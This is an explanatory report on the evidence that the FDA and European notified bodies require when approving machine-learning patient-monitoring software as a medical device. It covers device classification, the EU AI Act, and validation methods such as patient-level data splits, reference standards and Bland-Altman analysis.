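# Evidence for approving AI models as medical devices in patient monitoring

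## Medical devices, machine learning and patient monitoring

Patient monitoring means observing a person's body repeatedly or continuously, so that someone notices a change in time to act on it. On an ordinary hospital ward, a nurse measures pulse, blood pressure, temperature, breathing rate and blood oxygen every few hours. In intensive care, sensors on the skin and inside an artery send signals continuously to a bedside monitor. Watches and patches now collect some of the same signals from people at home. Software turns the signals into numbers and alarms, and a growing share of it contains a machine-learning model, which engineers fit to recorded data instead of writing every rule by hand.

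Most AI software for patient monitoring is legally a medical device, and its maker must show that it is safe and that it works. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews this evidence. In the European Union, the reviewer is usually a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU state has designated to assess devices before they can carry the CE mark, which allows them to be sold throughout the EU. Both assess the whole AI-enabled device, meaning a medical device in which at least one function relies on an AI model, together with its sensors, its display and the people who respond to it. Some engineers argue that the necessary evidence is easier to produce for a small model built on known physics or physiology than for a large model that learned everything from data. Whether they are right depends on what evidence the regulators want, which depends first on what the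 monitor does and what its maker says it is for.

### What monitoring models do

Some models measure a quantity, such as the oxygen saturation reported by a pulse oximeter, the clip on a patient's fingertip. *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019, revised June 2025), from the EU member states' Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), describes oximeter software that filters out the noise caused by movement and weak blood flow, computes the ratio of red to infrared light, and converts that ratio into an oxygen saturation. The conversion uses a lookup table based on the Beer-Lambert law, which relates the light a substance absorbs to its concentration. Testers compare the result with a blood sample drawn at the same moment, which supplies the reference standard, the measurement they take as the truth. Estimating blood pressure without a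 cuff is a harder measuring task.

Other models detect events as they happen, such as an irregular heart rhythm in an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Their output is yes or no, and the reference standard is often the judgement of cardiologists who read the same ECG. A model can miss a true event or raise a false alarm. Its detection rate, which clinicians call sensitivity, is the share of true events it detects.

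A third group of models predicts events, warning that a patient will probably deteriorate within some hours or that a person with heart failure will soon need hospital admission. These warnings can't be checked when they are issued, and if staff respond well the event may never happen, so a useful alarm looks like a false one in the records. Detection and prediction can also overlap, as when a sepsis detector raises an alarm before any doctor has recognised the infection and so works, in practice, as a predictor.

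### What a machine-learning model is

A model is a function that turns an input x into an output ŷ, and its behaviour depends on a set of adjustable numbers, the parameters θ:

ŷ = f(x; θ)

For a heart-rate model, x might be eight seconds of signal from a light sensor on the wrist and ŷ a number of beats per minute. The engineers collect many such inputs, each paired with a true value y, here the rate from an ECG recorded at the same time. Training is the search for the θ that makes the average error over these pairs as small as possible:

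minimise (1/N) × Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

where N is the number of pairs and L is a rule that scores the gap between the estimate and the truth, for instance its square. The function f may be a formula with two or three parameters or a neural network with millions.

A low error on the training data proves little, because a model with enough parameters can fit the quirks of the people and sensors it was trained on. Engineers therefore judge the finished model on test data that they kept out of training. Many also keep a third set for choosing between versions during development. They call it the "validation set", but regulators use "validation" to mean something else, so "tuning data" is a clearer name.

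A frozen (or "locked") model keeps the same parameters after release, so the same input always gives the same output until the maker issues a new version. An updating model continues to learn from the patients it monitors. The distinction matters for evidence because a test result applies only to the version tested. Makers can plan some updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which the regulator approves together with the device.

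### How intended use makes software a device

Intended use is what the maker says a product is for, including who will use it, on whom and where. The EU term is "intended purpose". In both the US and the EU, intended use determines whether software is a medical device. The US definition covers products meant for the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease, and the EU definition also names monitoring, prediction and prognosis.

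Suppose a company has an algorithm that counts heartbeats from a light sensor and first uses it in a sports watch to show runners their pulse. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), guidance dated 6 January, includes a similar product among its examples, a portable monitor of pulse rate or oxygen saturation for exercise and hiking. The agency does not intend to examine such products, and the MDCG likewise leaves fitness apps outside the device rules. The company then sells the same code, with the same parameters, to intensive-care units, where it sounds an alarm when a patient's heart slows dangerously. That product is a medical device in both the United States and the European Union, so the company must provide evidence that it did not need for the watch.

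The EU and the US consider risk at different points. The MDCG considers possible harm only when classifying software that already qualifies as a device. The FDA's wellness policy uses risk to decide which products it covers, including only low-risk products and excluding any that pierce the skin.

The FDA considers a product's advertising, user interface and actual function, as well as the maker's own description, when deciding whether it is a wellness product or a medical device. Blood pressure features have been the test case. In July 2025, according to the National Law Review, the agency sent a warning letter to the wearable sensor maker WHOOP, alleging that it had marketed a "Blood Pressure Insights" feature without the required authorisation. The letter cited WHOOP's references to daily blood pressure estimates and "medical grade" insights. Six months later, the agency revised its wellness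 guidance, adding the example of a wrist-worn product that reports sleep, pulse rate and blood pressure, the last two from a light sensor. The FDA accepts this as a wellness product provided that the maker has validated the blood pressure values.

The law firm Blank Rome, in *FDA Loosens the Reins on Wearable Tech*, sees this as a step back from the WHOOP letter, whereas FDA staff told manufacturers in a webinar that the policy's basic tenets had not changed. Both views are partly right. Estimating blood pressure at the wrist no longer makes a product a device by itself. But calling the product "medical grade" still would, because the agency excludes from the policy any product whose maker claims clinical accuracy or equivalence to an authorised device. It also excludes products that mention specific diseases or diagnostic thresholds, or whose alerts call for a particular clinical action.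 A watch may suggest that the wearer see a professional about an unusual reading if it names no condition and does not call the reading abnormal.

A wellness product has not passed any FDA review. The agency notes that coverage by its wellness policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective. It expects blood pressure values to be validated, and it accepts the manufacturer's own testing as one way to do this.

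### When advice to clinicians is a device

A maker that sells to hospitals might hope for a different exemption. In 2016 the US Congress took some clinical decision support, software that advises health professionals, out of the device definition. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current reading of that exemption. It dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced, with a minor correction, a version that was three weeks old. (FDA guidance records how the agency reads the law and binds neither side.) Software escapes only if it meets four conditions:

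1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a system that acquires signals.
2. It works on medical information of the ordinary kind, such as symptoms, test results or practice guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that he or she need not rely primarily on the software.

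Patient monitoring software usually fails the first criterion because it analyzes a pattern, which the FDA defines as multiple, sequential or repeated measurements. Hourly pulse oximetry and heart rate readings that software scans for signs of deterioration are a pattern, as are five successive intervals between heartbeats. A single blood pressure result from a legally marketed device is medical information. The FDA acknowledges that single and continuous readings lie on a continuum, and a few vital signs taken at separate clinic visits are generally not a pattern.

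Much of the remaining software is a device because it supports time-critical decisions. Software that analyses a patient's medical information to detect sepsis and alert staff is a device for this reason, whatever the form of its inputs. So is software that predicts a heart-failure hospitalisation from daily heart rate, oxygen saturation and blood pressure. The FDA reasons that a clinician in a hurry cannot review the basis of the advice and will tend to over-rely on it, which is known as automation bias.

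The time horizon of a prediction can decide its legal status. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that estimates the risk of a future cardiovascular event from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, even though the software gives a single output. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it is a device that remains under the FDA's oversight. The allowance for single recommendations, where only one is clinically appropriate, is new since the 2022 version of the guidance, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

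A few monitoring products do fit the exemption. One of the FDA's examples tracks how many steps a day a patient with chronic lung disease walks and gives the doctor a list of follow-up options, such as an office visit or a breathing test. Unlike an alarm on a hospital ward, it does not deal with anything urgent. It shows the patient's averages beside those of similar patients and points out days with missing data.

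EU law has no matching exemption. The MDCG treats software as a device if it combines general medical knowledge with a patient's own data to recommend diagnosis or treatment. Systems that only store or display intensive-care readings are not devices, but a module that generates alarms from those readings is.

### Risk classes and the routes to market

The US sorts medical devices into three classes, which determine how they reach the market. Class I covers the simplest devices, most of which need no FDA review before sale. Class II covers moderate-risk devices, such as bedside heart monitors with rate alarms. For most Class II devices, the maker files a 510(k) submission to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise new kinds of safety questions.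 The evidence therefore mostly compares the new device with its predicate.

A new kind of device with no predicate falls into class III by default. If its risk is low or moderate, the maker can instead make a De Novo request. If the FDA agrees, it places the device in class I or II and usually specifies the tests that later devices of the type must pass. The device can then serve as a predicate for others. Devices that sustain life or carry the highest risks belong in class III and need premarket approval, for which the maker must show safety and effectiveness directly, normally with clinical trials. Strictly, the FDA "clears" a 510(k) device and "approves" only a device that goes through premarket approval, though people outside the field speak of approval for all these devices.

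The EU has four classes, I, IIa, IIb and III. Under Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation, the rule written for software, the class follows from the use that people make of the output:

- Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa. It rises to IIb if such a decision could cause serious deterioration or a surgical intervention, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration.
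- Software that monitors physiological processes is also in class IIa. It rises to IIb if it monitors vital parameters whose variations could put the patient in immediate danger.
- All other software is in class I.

The MDCG counts breathing, heart rate, blood pressure, blood gases, brain function and body temperature as vital. If several rules fit a device, the strictest applies. The following classifications apply the MDCG's examples and the FDA's classes to the heartbeat algorithm.

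| The maker's claim for the algorithm | US | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Shows pulse during exercise | Wellness product, no review | Not a device |
| Takes readings at check-ups or for patients at home | Class II | Class IIa |
| Watches patients continuously in intensive care | Class II | Class IIb |
| Finds abnormal heartbeats and informs a physician, to guide diagnosis | Class II | Class IIb |

The second group in Rule 11 covers only software that does nothing beyond monitoring. Much monitoring software also influences decisions, and the first group then applies as well. The MDCG provides a grid that classifies such software by the seriousness of the patient's condition and the significance of the information. Sepsis would surely count as critical, so a model that diagnoses it would be in class III, while one that only drives the next steps in care would be in class IIb. A single sentence in the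 instructions for use can move a product between these classes.

A notified body must be involved in assessing devices in classes IIa, IIb and III before they can carry the CE mark, while makers of class I software assess conformity themselves. The law firm Gleiss Lutz observes that virtually no medical device software is in class I under the current Rule 11, so almost any monitoring model that counts as a device in the EU will go before a notified body. The EU's AI Act will add its own requirements. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a rewording of Rule 11 that could let more software into class I, according to Covington's *European Commission Announces Long-Awaited Proposal to Simplify EU Medical Device Regulations* (2025), but the Parliament and the member states have not yet adopted it.

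### Verification and the two kinds of validation

Whatever the class, the evidence for a model includes verification, technical validation and clinical validation. Verification shows that the makers built the software as specified. Technical validation, also known as analytical validation, uses independent data to show that the output is accurate against a reference measurement. Clinical validation shows that the output is meaningful and useful for the intended patients in the intended care.

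The split between the two validations goes back to a 2017 document by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators. The FDA adopted this document as its own guidance, then withdrew that guidance on 7 January 2026, as JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports. However, the FDA's decision-support guidance, issued three weeks later, still refers readers to the forum's copy.

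For the heartbeat algorithm in intensive care, verification would confirm that the code does what the design documents specify, including the delay before the alarm sounds. Technical validation would compare its heart rates with those from an ECG in patients whose data were not used in training. Clinical validation would have to establish that the alarm gives nurses information they need about these patients in time to act on it.

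## What the FDA and European notified bodies ask to see

Test results are a small part of the file that a maker submits for review. If a heart-rate algorithm has a small average error, a reviewer will also want to know which patients the engineers recorded, what the software does when a sensor comes loose, and what instructions the nurse receives. No single law lists everything the file must contain. Makers assemble the list from statutes and regulations, which bind them, and from guidance, questionnaires and technical standards, which mostly don't. A maker may ignore the non-binding texts if it can persuade the reviewer in some other way that the device meets the law.

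### The FDA's draft guidance and its legal weight

The most complete American list is the FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), issued on 7 January and based on the agency's experience of reviewing AI-enabled devices. It covers all the main routes to market, from the 510(k) to premarket approval. Each of its nine main sections deals with one part of the submission, and the agency explains why it wants the information, what the maker should provide and where to put it.

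In October 2026 the text was still a draft. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* had put the final version on the B-list, for documents the agency publishes as resources permit. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that the final version had since become one of the top priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. Final guidance on pulse oximeters, which bears more directly on monitoring, is in the second tier.

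The draft will not be binding even if finalised, but parts of it rest on requirements that already are. Manufacturers must supply labelling with adequate directions for use. They must also follow design controls, which include validating the device under actual or simulated conditions of use and reviewing design changes before making them.

These controls belong to the US quality system rules, which since 2 February 2026 have incorporated ISO 13485, the international quality management standard for device makers. European notified bodies use the same standard, so a company can keep largely one quality system for both markets. The FDA does not generally check compliance with these rules when it reviews a 510(k), but a company can include records from its quality system in the submission as evidence.

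Manufacturers were wary of the draft. McCarty (2025) reported in *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions* that two major trade associations argued it partly repeats existing guidance. The complaint has some basis for the risk file, since the FDA refers readers to its general guidance on device software. The requests about training and test data are much more specific to AI.

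### What goes into an American submission

A submission describes the device before it reports any results. For the heartbeat algorithm in intensive care, the maker would state that the device uses AI, list the compatible sensors, and explain who will see the alarm and what they will do about it. The FDA also asks how much the device automates compared with current care.

If a hospital can change the alarm threshold, the maker should describe who may do so, whether the setting applies to one patient, one site or a whole hospital network, and how staff can tell which setting is active. The maker should also report the performance range at each predefined setting. For a cuffless blood pressure device that users must calibrate, the maker should explain when to calibrate and how users can recognise a calibration that has gone wrong.

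Labelling covers a device's labels and all the written material that accompanies it. Federal rules require it, and the FDA reviews it before sale, but the detailed contents in the agency's draft guidance are recommendations. The FDA suggests telling users where the development and test data came from, how many patients they covered and how the maker established the reference standard. It also recommends giving performance figures with confidence intervals and breaking them down by important subgroups, generally defined by patient characteristics such as sex, age, race and disease severity, and by site and recording equipment.

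The labelling should explain what happens if an input disappears, which matters for a wireless patch that can lose contact with the skin. It should also mention limitations too mild for a formal warning, such as training data that included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease. The requested detail extends to how input fields are defined. A hospital and a manufacturer may both store a field called "sex", with one recording sex at birth and the other self-reported sex, and a model that uses this field will receive the wrong information without any visible error. Manufacturers can summarize the main facts in a short, structured model card, though the FDA does not require one.

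The risk management file contains a plan, an assessment and a report. The FDA recommends two standards for it: ISO 14971, the general standard for managing the risks of medical devices, and AAMI CR34971, which applies ISO 14971 to machine learning. The agency also includes the risk that users lack information or misunderstand it, which engineers can easily overlook. For example, a nurse who does not know that an algorithm performs badly during an irregular heart rhythm may assume a patient is well because the monitor has not sounded an alarm.

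On data, the FDA reasons that the model is part of the device's mechanism of action, so that reviewers can't understand the device without knowing how the maker collected, processed and labelled the data behind it. The request extends to training data and test data alike:

- the clinical sites, the period of collection, the criteria for including patients and the size of each dataset;
- how clinicians or instruments established the reference standard, and how uncertain it is;
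- who annotated the data, with what training, and how they settled disagreements;
- how the developers were kept away from the test data, which should generally come from different sites;
- why the patients and the recording conditions represent the intended use.

A European company that trained its model on European patients should expect the FDA to ask about bias, because the agency names data from outside the US as a possible source of bias where demographics, medical practice or the standard of care differ.

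The next part of the file describes the model, including its inputs, outputs and architecture, how the engineers trained it, and how they chose its thresholds. The FDA defines a model broadly, as a mathematical construct that generates an inference or prediction from new data. A formula with three parameters fitted to patient recordings could therefore need this part of the file as a neural network does, although its maker would have much less to describe. The agency notes that many of its recommendations matter most for deep learning and neural networks, and it scales the testing it expects to the risk of the device, but it does not exempt small models. It attributes part of the opacity of AI devices to their reliance on correlations that may not match any plausible biological mechanism, so a model built on a physiological equation has an initial advantage on that point.

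The validation section reports test results, including performance on independent data and, where needed, tests with the intended users. After release, accuracy can fall when inputs change, as when a hospital replaces its sensors, which the FDA calls data drift. Makers who rely on performance monitoring to control such risks should describe their monitoring plan. Those who plan updates in advance can follow the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which is final, unlike the broader draft.

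Cybersecurity has a firmer legal basis than most other items on the list because, since 2023, US law has required makers of internet-capable devices to submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. The FDA's draft guidance also covers threats particular to AI, such as tampering with training data.

The last item is a summary that the FDA publishes after it authorises the device. Hospitals choosing a monitor can't see the confidential file, so this summary may be the only official account of the evidence they see. The FDA provides a sample 510(k) summary with a completed model card.

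The predicate in a 510(k) need not contain any AI, as long as the new device meets the usual conditions for substantial equivalence. This helps the heartbeat algorithm, because conventional monitors provide the same output. Fewer conventional devices could serve as predicates for a device that predicts deterioration hours ahead.

### The discussion paper on generative AI

The draft suits models that return a number or an alarm better than generative AI, which composes text or other content and can answer the same question differently each time. MedTech Dive reported in the autumn of 2026 that no medical device on the US market yet used generative AI in a regulated way.

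The FDA opened the subject of generative AI devices on 18 August 2026 with a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Its web page states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change of policy, and does not convey what evidence the agency will expect in future submissions. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counted 26 questions in the paper, covering risk, evaluation before sale, monitoring afterwards, files on the underlying foundation models, and AI agents. By the time RAPS's *GenAI* summarised the responses, the agency had received more than 500 comments with competing advice.

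The paper sketches a risk framework with two axes: the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, and how independently the software acts. Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* lists four levels of independence: informing without directing, directing an action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting autonomously. A risk score for a future cardiovascular event belongs to the first level, and a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care belongs to the second. Software that summarizes a patient's night would probably only inform, whereas software that adjusted the oxygen supply by itself would act autonomously.

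The FDA is considering an evaluation procedure modelled on the training and licensing of doctors. The maker would first test the device on benchmarks, which are reusable tests of clinical knowledge, analytical ability and safe behaviour. It would then confirm the results clinically, for example on past patients' data, in a prospective study, or by shadow deployment, in which the software runs in a hospital but staff do not act on its output. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the agency would judge the finished product that the user sees, not the foundation model alone.

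Lenz, a specialist in device regulation, points out that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names. She adds that makers derive acceptance criteria from design requirements, but the paper doesn't explain how to write such requirements for a device whose outputs vary. The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz recalls that the agency has suggested this before but, in her experience, has been reluctant to do it. Nothing has changed yet for makers of patient monitors, and a company that adds a generative feature today has no dedicated list of evidence to follow.

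### The notified bodies' questionnaire

In Europe, the binding requirements start with the Medical Device Regulation. Annex I sets general safety and performance requirements for every device, and Annex II sets out the technical documentation the maker must prepare. Software makers must follow the state of the art in development, risk management, verification and validation. Neither annex has rules specific to training data.

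Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, and its German counterpart, IG-NB, jointly adopted the 28-page questionnaire *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* on 14 November 2024. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) had asked notified bodies for common guidance to help manufacturers with their applications. The questionnaire is not mandatory, and the associations do not claim it is complete. Version 1 covers only device law, and the associations left the AI Act's specific requirements to a comprehensive revision.

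The questionnaire sets requirements for the maker's processes, not for the product. The notified bodies ask whether the maker derived its accuracy target from the intended use and the state of the art, whether it wrote the target down, and how it checks the result. The questionnaire does not specify how accurate a heart-rate alarm has to be. The notified bodies argue that AI-based devices can be safe only if the maker controls every phase of the life cycle.

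The order of the questions follows that life cycle. A short opening part covers staff competence and documentation. By far the longest part concerns development, from the intended use through software requirements, data and model training to usability, clinical evaluation and release. The final part deals with installation, surveillance after sale and the product's retirement. Six questions, in paraphrase, give the flavour:

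- Has the maker compared AI with alternative methods, and does the clinical benefit outweigh any risk that the AI adds?
- Does the model's output trigger alarms or serve as a safeguard, and what happens if a single fault occurs?
- How does the system behave when its inputs do not meet the specification?
- Why is the number of records sufficient, and why do they represent the target population?
- How does the maker document that the test data played no part in training?
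- Could the model's predictions change the very outcomes that it predicts?

The last question is difficult for any deterioration alarm, because the alarm is meant to change the outcome it predicts. The associations call this problem "performative prediction" and suggest watching for shifts in the data and, if necessary, using an unaffected control group. Setting up such a group on a hospital ward would be ethically and practically hard once staff believe the alarm works.

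Several questions bear directly on the case for small physics-based models. A maker must justify its choice of model, for instance by comparing different ones, and must assess how far the results rest on causal relationships. The associations also observe that demonstrating conformity is harder for products that use sophisticated statistical learning than for software with explicit, deterministic algorithms. This observation supports the case for small physics-based models, and it comes from the people who assess the devices. The difference lies mostly in whether the algorithm is explicit, since a frozen neural network is also deterministic but no one can read its reasoning from its parameters. The first question on the list treats the conventional method as the competitor that a large model has to beat.

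Where a law or standard supports a question, the associations cite the clause. For questions on intended use and risk management, they mostly cite the Medical Device Regulation or standards such as ISO 13485 and ISO 14971. They cite no law or standard for five of the eight questions about how people label data, so a maker who disputes one of those five is disputing the notified bodies' own view of good practice.

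In the sections on data, the notified body associations use "validation data" as engineers do, to mean data for tuning a model, a usage the FDA advises makers to avoid in submissions. A company that reuses a European document in the US without changing the term could appear to have tuned its model on the data meant to prove that the model works.

The notified bodies do not currently consider devices that keep learning in the field to be certifiable, unless the manufacturer ensures that the device continues to operate safely within the limits of its documented validation.

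### High-risk duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, adds a second set of binding requirements. Its most detailed product duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems. AI in a medical device is high-risk if the AI is itself the device, or a safety component of it, and a notified body has to assess that device. Most monitoring software in class IIa or above will meet both conditions. This category is much coarser than the device classes, so it can include both a pulse monitor for home use and a tool that diagnoses sepsis.

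Seven articles contain the requirements for high-risk systems:

- Article 9: a risk management system that runs throughout the life cycle and also covers risks to fundamental rights.
- Article 10: data governance. Training, tuning and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, and the provider must look for bias.
- Article 11: technical documentation, complete before the system goes on the market.
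- Article 12: automatic recording of events in logs.
- Article 13: instructions that let the organisation using the system interpret its output and know its limits.
- Article 14: human oversight, so that the people in charge can understand the system's limits, resist automation bias, and override or stop it.
- Article 15: appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, with the accuracy figures declared in the instructions.

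Device makers already do much of the work required by Articles 9, 11 and 13 because device law has similar requirements. Article 10 is a larger change because it creates legal duties on data issues that notified bodies could previously raise only as a matter of good practice.

In June 2025 the MDCG and the AI Board, which brings together member states' representatives under the AI Act, published an FAQ, MDCG 2025-6, on how the two laws fit together. A product's device class helps to decide whether it is high-risk under the AI Act, but being high-risk does not raise its device class. Makers may keep a single set of technical documentation for both laws and build the AI Act's requirements into their existing quality system. Like other MDCG guidance, the FAQ is not binding, and it predates an important amendment to the Act.

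### The new date and the unfinished standards

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, keeps medical devices under the high-risk requirements but moves the deadline for device makers to meet them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Union adopted it on 8 July 2026.

Late standards were a main reason for the delay. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard whose reference the Commission publishes in the EU's Official Journal. A maker that follows one is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. Without such standards, each maker and its notified body must decide what "sufficiently representative" data means for a blood pressure model. The legislators acknowledged that slow preparation of standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures had made compliance more burdensome than expected. They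 also want the Commission to ask the standards organisations for further documents that would serve both the AI Act and product laws such as the device regulation. These will build on the AI Act's own harmonised standards, so they will probably arrive even later.

The amendment also narrows the term "safety component" to AI whose intended purpose, as the provider defines it, is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. An alarm for a dangerously slow heartbeat would meet this definition, but an AI feature that only makes a bedside monitor more convenient to operate would not. The distinction does not affect software that is itself a medical device.

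It is also uncertain who will carry out the assessments. For 18 months from 27 July 2026, notified bodies that already assess medical devices may, under certain conditions, also assess high-risk AI. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the requirements apply to devices. To continue, these bodies will need a designation under the AI Act. They can apply at any time, and the legislators have provided for a single application and a unified assessment to speed up the process. If few bodies are designated before the period ends, makers could face a queue just as the requirements take effect.

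To limit duplication, the amendment confirms that makers can include the AI Act's quality management requirements in their existing quality system. It also lets the Commission relax a particular AI Act requirement for particular products where device law already provides equivalent protection. The Commission would do this through delegated acts, which are rules that supplement a law within limits set by the legislators. Risk management seems a natural candidate, at least for risks to health, but the data requirements in Article 10 seem unlikely to qualify because device law has no comparable rules.

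### The proposal to take devices out of direct application

The Commission's December 2025 proposal to simplify device law goes further and would move the device regulations from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products in Section B, and their own sector's laws are to adopt corresponding requirements later. Legislators left devices in Section A when they amended the Act in July 2026, but the December proposal is still pending.

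MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' association, has argued for the move because two overlapping laws mean double work. In the notified bodies' questionnaire, Team-NB and IG-NB acknowledge that the AI Act overlaps considerably with existing device rules and standards. However, overlap in risk management and documentation does not justify dropping the requirements that do not overlap. If devices left Section A before data requirements were written into device law, the most detailed European text on training data for a monitor would again be a voluntary questionnaire. Patients and doctors have more to lose from that gap than manufacturers do. The delegated acts are a more cautious way to reduce the double work, because the Commission can use them only where equivalent protection already exists.

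Until the legislators decide, a maker applying for a CE mark has to satisfy device law now and plan for Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act to apply from August 2028. As the table shows, most of what it prepares for the FDA can also be used in Europe. The AI Act articles in the right-hand column all apply from the same 2028 date.

| Evidence item | US source | EU source |
|---|---|---|
| Device description | FDA draft, not binding | Device regulation, Annex II, binding; questionnaire |
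| Labelling and instructions | Federal labelling rules, binding; detailed contents in the draft | Device regulation, Annex I, binding; AI Act, Article 13 |
| Risk assessment | Draft and ISO 14971, not binding | Device regulation, Annex I, binding; AI Act, Article 9 |
| Data management | Draft, not binding | Questionnaire, not binding; AI Act, Article 10 |
| Model description | Draft, not binding | Device regulation, Annex II, in general terms; questionnaire; AI Act, Article 11 |
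| Validation | Design controls, binding; detailed methods in the draft | Device regulation, binding; questionnaire; AI Act, Article 15 |
| Monitoring after release | Reporting of deaths and serious injuries, binding; performance monitoring in the draft | Surveillance duties in the device regulation, binding; questionnaire |
| Planned changes to the model | FDA final guidance, not binding | Questionnaire: significant changes may need a new assessment |
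| Cybersecurity | Statute for internet-capable devices, binding; AI threats in the draft | Device regulation, Annex I, binding; AI Act, Article 15 |
| Public summary | 510(k) summary or statement, binding; model card optional | Device regulation, binding for class III and implantable devices only |

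## Technical validation: test data, reference measurements and other hospitals

In technical validation, testers compare each model output with a reference measurement. When a result is misleading, it is usually because the test patients were too similar to the training patients or because the engineers kept adjusting the model after seeing its test score. The FDA addresses these problems in the validation section and Appendix C of its draft guidance on AI-enabled devices.

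### Separating test data by patient and by site

Continuous monitoring produces many recordings from few people. Fifty patients who each wear a sensor for two days yield more than a million eight-second windows. If engineers shuffle the windows and set a fifth aside for testing, almost every test window will come seconds after a training window from the same patient. A large network can then match each patient's pulse shape to the blood pressure recorded with it in training. The test error will be small but a poor guide to how the device works on new patients. Engineers avoid this by splitting the data by patient, so that all of one person's recordings are in either the training set or the test set.

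Even when development and test data are split by patient, all the patients may come from one hospital, with one brand of sensor and one set of nursing routines. The FDA generally considers a single site inadequate for judging whether data represent the intended patients. It suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate, and mentions mixing large academic hospitals with community ones. If the same accidental pattern appears in both the development and test data, using it will improve the model's test score. For example, if the sickest patients at one hospital wear one type of sensor and everyone else wears another, a model could score well there by telling the sensors apart.

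Information can also leak from test to training less obviously, for instance when engineers choose input features using the whole dataset before they split it. Team-NB and IG-NB ask makers to investigate and rule out "label leakage", in which an input already contains a trace of the answer. For example, antibiotic orders can leak the answer to a sepsis predictor, since a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection.

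Engineers may remove bad recordings from the training set, but the FDA wants them to process test data only as the finished device will process real signals. If a manufacturer cuts noisy stretches out of the test set by hand, the test does not measure how the device will perform on the noisy signals it receives in use.

### Choosing the reference standard

Every reference standard has its own errors. Blood pressure has two main reference methods. In auscultation, a trained observer listens to the artery with a stethoscope while a cuff deflates. An arterial line, a catheter inside an artery, records the pressure at every beat. FDA's *Cuffless Non-invasive Blood Pressure Measuring Devices* (2026), draft guidance from 23 January, generally recommends auscultation for devices that take occasional readings and the arterial line for devices that measure continuously. Doctors place arterial lines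 mostly in patients who are very ill or having surgery, so the best reference for a continuous monitor is hardest to obtain in the healthy people who might wear one at home.

When cardiologists supply the reference, as they usually do for an irregular heart rhythm, the FDA asks how many took part and what information they had. It also asks for a measure of how much their readings vary, both between cardiologists and when the same cardiologist reads a recording twice. If two cardiologists disagree on one recording in ten, a model that disagrees with each of them as often may be no worse than they are.

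Deterioration is even harder to measure. Researchers often count a transfer to intensive care as deterioration, but transfers also depend on whether a bed is free and how cautious the doctor is. A model that predicts transfers accurately has therefore partly learned how that hospital decides whom to transfer.

The people who establish any reference should not see the model's output, and the people who use or interpret the output should not see the reference. The FDA calls this masking and also applies it to developers, who should not see the test data. The maker should also decide in advance how to handle cases in which the reference is missing or equivocal.

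### Freezing the model before the test

A test result applies only to the version tested, so the FDA asks how the released version differs from the tested one and how the differences could affect safety. It also rules out adjusting the model based on the test results.

Choosing the best of several models on one test set can overstate its performance by chance. Suppose engineers build 20 versions of an alarm, each of which would catch 85% of events in the long run, and try them all on the same 100 test events. If the versions' errors were independent, the best would score about 92% by luck alone. Choosing it would turn the test set into tuning data, and its score would fall back towards 85% in use. Testing the chosen version on a fresh test set would give a fairer estimate, though collecting one takes time and money.

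The FDA recommends that device makers write the study protocol and the statistical plan before the validation study begins, even if the recordings already exist. The plan should set the main measure of success, the value needed to pass, the number of patients and the subgroups. If the maker departs from the plan or repeats a test, it should explain why.

### Measuring a quantity: bias and limits of agreement

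When a model estimates a quantity, each comparison gives an error, the estimate minus the reference. The mean of the errors is the bias, which reveals whether the device tends to read high or low. Their standard deviation (SD) measures the scatter. The two combine into the limits of agreement:

bias ± 1.96 × SD

If the errors follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie between these limits. The FDA lists this method, called Bland-Altman analysis, among the usual measures for continuous outputs, along with mean absolute error and root mean squared error. Correlation is a poor substitute, because a device that always reads 20 mmHg too high can still correlate perfectly with the reference.

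Roth, Bothe and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of the ABPMpro ambulatory blood pressure monitor in the general population*, tested a cuff monitor that patients wear during daily life. In its inflation mode, the systolic readings (the higher of the two blood pressure numbers) had a bias of 0.7 mmHg and an SD of 7.3 mmHg, so the limits of agreement run from about −14 to +15 mmHg. A patient whose true systolic pressure is 120 mmHg could get a reading from about 106 to 135. The bias is well within the usual international limit, and the scatter is also within its limit.

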